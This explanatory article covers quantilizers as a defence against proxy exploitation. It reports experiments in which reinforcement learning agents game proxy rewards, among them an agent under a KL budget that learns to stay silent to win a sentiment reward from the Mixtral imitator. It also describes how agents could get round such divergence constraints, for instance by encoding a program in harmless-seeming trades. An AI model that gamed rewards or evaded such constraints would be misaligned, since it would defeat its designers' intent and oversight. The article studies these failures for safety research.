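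### Three early experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, giving each agent a proxy that differed from the true goal. In the first, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy is the score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true value is the score minus a penalty for doing this.

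The reinforcement learning agents exploited the proxy every time. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Carey built quantilizers by training networks to imitate the top fraction of recordings of human play, ranked by proxy score. The quantilizers achieved a higher true value than the reinforcement learning agents in all three games.

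The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the recordings. The 0.01-quantilizer was clearly better at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. This is the reverse of what the theory suggests, since pinball is the only one of the three where the hidden part is never positive. The amount of data may explain some of this. The top 1% contains about 38 of the 3,835 hopping recordings but only four of the 380 for pinball, which is very little for a network to learn from. The networks also only approximate the recorded play, and may take actions that no player took.

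### Choosing how hard to select

A quantilizer fails if q is too large, because most of the actions it picks from are mediocre. With q = 0.5 in the running example, the average true value is only 0.62. It also fails if q is so small that harmful actions make up much of the top fraction, as at q = 0.001. Sometimes no q works because every high-scoring action is harmful, and then the designer needs a different proxy.

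An agent could instead pick from all actions that score within some percentage of the highest score. It would avoid mediocre actions but be more likely to pick harmful ones. In the running example, the actions within 10% of the highest score are those above 5.4. Over 99.9% of them are exploits, because almost no ordinary actions score that high.

The designer can also change the task so that safe actions score well. An agent asked to make one paperclip, with wire and pliers beside it and no reward for making a second, can earn the full reward in many harmless ways. People can usually tell that a harmless way exists, and a moderate q should then be enough to find one.

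The designer can also calculate q from what they know about the error. If the average cost over the base distribution is at most k, the average true value is at least the average corrected score minus k/q, so the designer picks the q that makes this lower bound highest. In the running example, k is about 0.01 and the best q is 0.03. If k were half as large, the best q would be about 0.017. A better proxy therefore allows harder selection, and the designer can calculate how much harder.

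A more elaborate version gives each action a probability distribution for its true value and measures error by how improbable the actual value is under that distribution. Held-out data provide a limit on the average error, and the designer chooses the policy with the best worst case within that limit. Unlike a quantilizer, this policy leaves out the highest-scoring actions when their estimates are very uncertain.

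Held-out data can badly understate this average. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the actual value. For ordinary actions in the running example, it averages 0.91. An exploit is about 175 standard deviations from its prediction, which gives an error of roughly 15,000 and raises the average over the whole base distribution to about 2.4. A designer with 1,000 measurements that include no exploits would still see 0.91. Statistical bounds on such averages typically require a maximum for any single error, but the error under a normal distribution has no maximum.

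### Repeated choices

Quantilizing each decision separately weakens the protection against harm that depends on how the decisions combine. A sequence of T decisions can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution. For two decisions with q = 1/8, the limit is 64, compared with 8 if the pair is quantilized as a single choice.

If the decisions are independent and their losses add up, the original bound still applies to the total. In the running example, an agent that makes 300 choices with q = 0.03 has a 63% chance of taking at least one exploit, but the average true value per choice remains 1.48. This is acceptable if each exploit only causes a loss of 100, but not if the first one ends the project.

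When harm comes from a pattern of decisions, the total isn't the sum of the harms from each decision, as with the insulin policy that lowered each dose slightly. Another example is an agent that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution does each half the time. No single decision can become more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. But if another computer records the decisions as ones and zeros and eventually runs the result as a program, the agent could write any program through trades that are each harmless on their own.

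The designer could quantilize the whole sequence as a single choice, which restores the limit of 1/q but, leaving exploits aside, yields much less true value. Picking from the top 3% of sequences of 300 choices gives a total true value of about 31, compared with about 544 for quantilizing each choice.

Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) handles repeated decisions by assuming that costs add up across steps. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The unknown cost is treated as an unknown penalty in the reward. An algorithm can then find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. This policy needs to consider only the current state and, in some versions, the time. The designer still has to justify the assumption that no harm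 comes from the combination of actions beyond the sum of the costs at each step.

### Is a quantilizer just a limited search?

Some people object that a quantilizer is effectively a maximizer whose output is limited to n bits. If one strategy in 2^n is good enough for a quantilizer, the maximizer can specify such a strategy in about n bits by giving its position in a pseudo-random list. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random bits, any n-bit program has a probability of about 1 in 2^n, so a quantilizer with q slightly smaller than that does at least as well as the best such program. If so, people who doubt that restricting an AI's output is enough to make it safe should have the same doubts about quantilizers.

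The equivalence holds, but it is between proxy scores, and the second half depends on a base distribution of random programs. Human behaviour is a very different base. Short programs that seize control of a data centre are fairly common among random programs but should be extremely rare among the things staff do at work. The protection comes from limiting which actions the agent searches, and choosing among them at random adds little by itself. Taking the best of 33 actions drawn from the trusted base gives nearly the same cap as a 0.03-quantilizer.

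The objection is stronger for very small q. A result that people achieve once in a million attempts requires a q of about one in a million. To keep the risk of a disaster at 1%, the designer must then know that people cause one at most once in 100 million attempts. A quantilizer can easily provide results that are very good by human standards, but it can't achieve a result no human would achieve, for the same reason that it can't cause a disaster no human would cause.

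A quantilizer is also harder to build when q is small. An agent can easily draw 1,000 answers from a language model and pick from the top 30, but a very small q could require a trillion draws, which isn't feasible. The agent would instead have to search or be trained to quantilize. Replying to a comment on Forethought's newsletter, an author at the research organization called training a quantilizer an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

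An agent that aims only for a good enough score might build a maximizer to get it. MIRI points out that a quantilizer is less likely to do this, because people rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer and the quantilizer can do so at most 1/q times as often. This argument also depends on the base distribution matching how people actually act.

### When the base distribution is itself learned

Designers rarely have the real distribution of human actions, so they train a model to imitate people and use it as the base distribution. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the model has seen too little data to rule it out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A 0.001-quantilizer built on the model can take that action every time. The designer has to audit what the model produces, because auditing the people's behaviour would not reveal the problem.

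*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines this problem for agents with a limit on their KL divergence from an imitator. An agent can be close to the imitator but far from the people the imitator was meant to copy. For example, suppose the imitator takes an action with a probability of 1% and people never take it. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

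The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable model of human behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. For any model, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event happens and then predicts actions that pursue the proxy. If describing the event and the new behaviour takes 20 extra bits, the second model starts with at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. Until the event happens, both models fit the data equally well, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights. Once it happens, the agent can follow the second model and pursue the proxy almost perfectly, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits.

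More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events rarer. This happens extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

They also tested whether an agent would exploit a real imitator, the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (a unit based on natural logarithms) for the whole conversation.

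With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student replied with nothing. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the agent's in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

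A budget of 10 nats is enough to make behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000 happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations, so the agent had probably moved further from real teachers than from the model. When they lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, silence stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the divergence per token (a word or piece of a word).

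The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the test does not show that reward-seeking behaviour in general is simple enough to exploit. The ideal imitator in the theorem is also very different from any real model. Still, the proxy clearly scored a silent teacher highly, and the imitator failed to rule that behaviour out.

Replacing KL divergence with a different measure can make the problem worse. Cohen and colleagues show that with a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes), the agent raises the probability only of actions with the highest proxy value, even if the base distribution is exactly the trusted one. In the running example, a limit of 1% would let the agent move 1% of its choices to exploits, lowering the average true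 value to about −1.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the base. It keeps a set of models that fit the data well enough and gives each action the lowest probability any of them gives it. Suppose three models put the probability of braking at 50%, 60% and 70%, and of swerving at 50%, 40% and 30%. The imitator brakes 50% of the time, swerves 30% of the time, and asks a human for help the remaining 20% of the time.

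If the correct model of the human is in the set, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the human does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then within the same divergence of the human. Similarly, a quantilizer that makes an action at most 1/q times as likely as the imitator does also makes it at most 1/q times as likely as the human does, so an action the human never takes has a probability of zero. The cube of the probability of asking for help, summed over all time, is finite, so the agent asks less and less over time.

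The guarantee depends on realizability, and nobody knows how to compute the imitator efficiently. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. If all the models shared an error, even the lowest of their estimates would be too high.

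### The Bayesian rejoinder

A designer with a good error model can do better than a quantilizer. In the running example, an agent that knows to reject scores above 4 can choose from 10,000 candidates and get an average true value of 3.0, about twice what the best quantilizer gets. A Bayesian agent also never expects to gain by choosing at random, because no mixture of actions has a higher expected value than the best action in it.

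Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that maximizing expected value works well if the agent properly accounts for all its knowledge and uncertainty. His argument about cautious rules implies that the designer could also build the quantilizer's theorem into the Bayesian mixture. He allows in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that there may still be a practical case for caution, because people may be too clever when they try to write down all their preferences, and an AI may be unable to correct for biases its designers can't estimate.

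The rejoinder works only if the agent's beliefs about the true value are well calibrated, a condition stated in the *AISC team report* (2023), from a team at AI Safety Camp that studied quantilizers. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski doubts that a working program can meet such a condition.

The theorem behind quantilizers gives a designer little basis for these beliefs. A designer may know that the average cost over the base distribution is 0.01. If the cost is spread evenly, every action has a cost of 0.01 and the agent should choose the highest-scoring action it can find. If only the highest-scoring actions carry the cost, the agent should avoid them. The average is the same in both cases, so the designer needs further evidence about which actions carry the cost before a Bayesian agent can use the average to choose.
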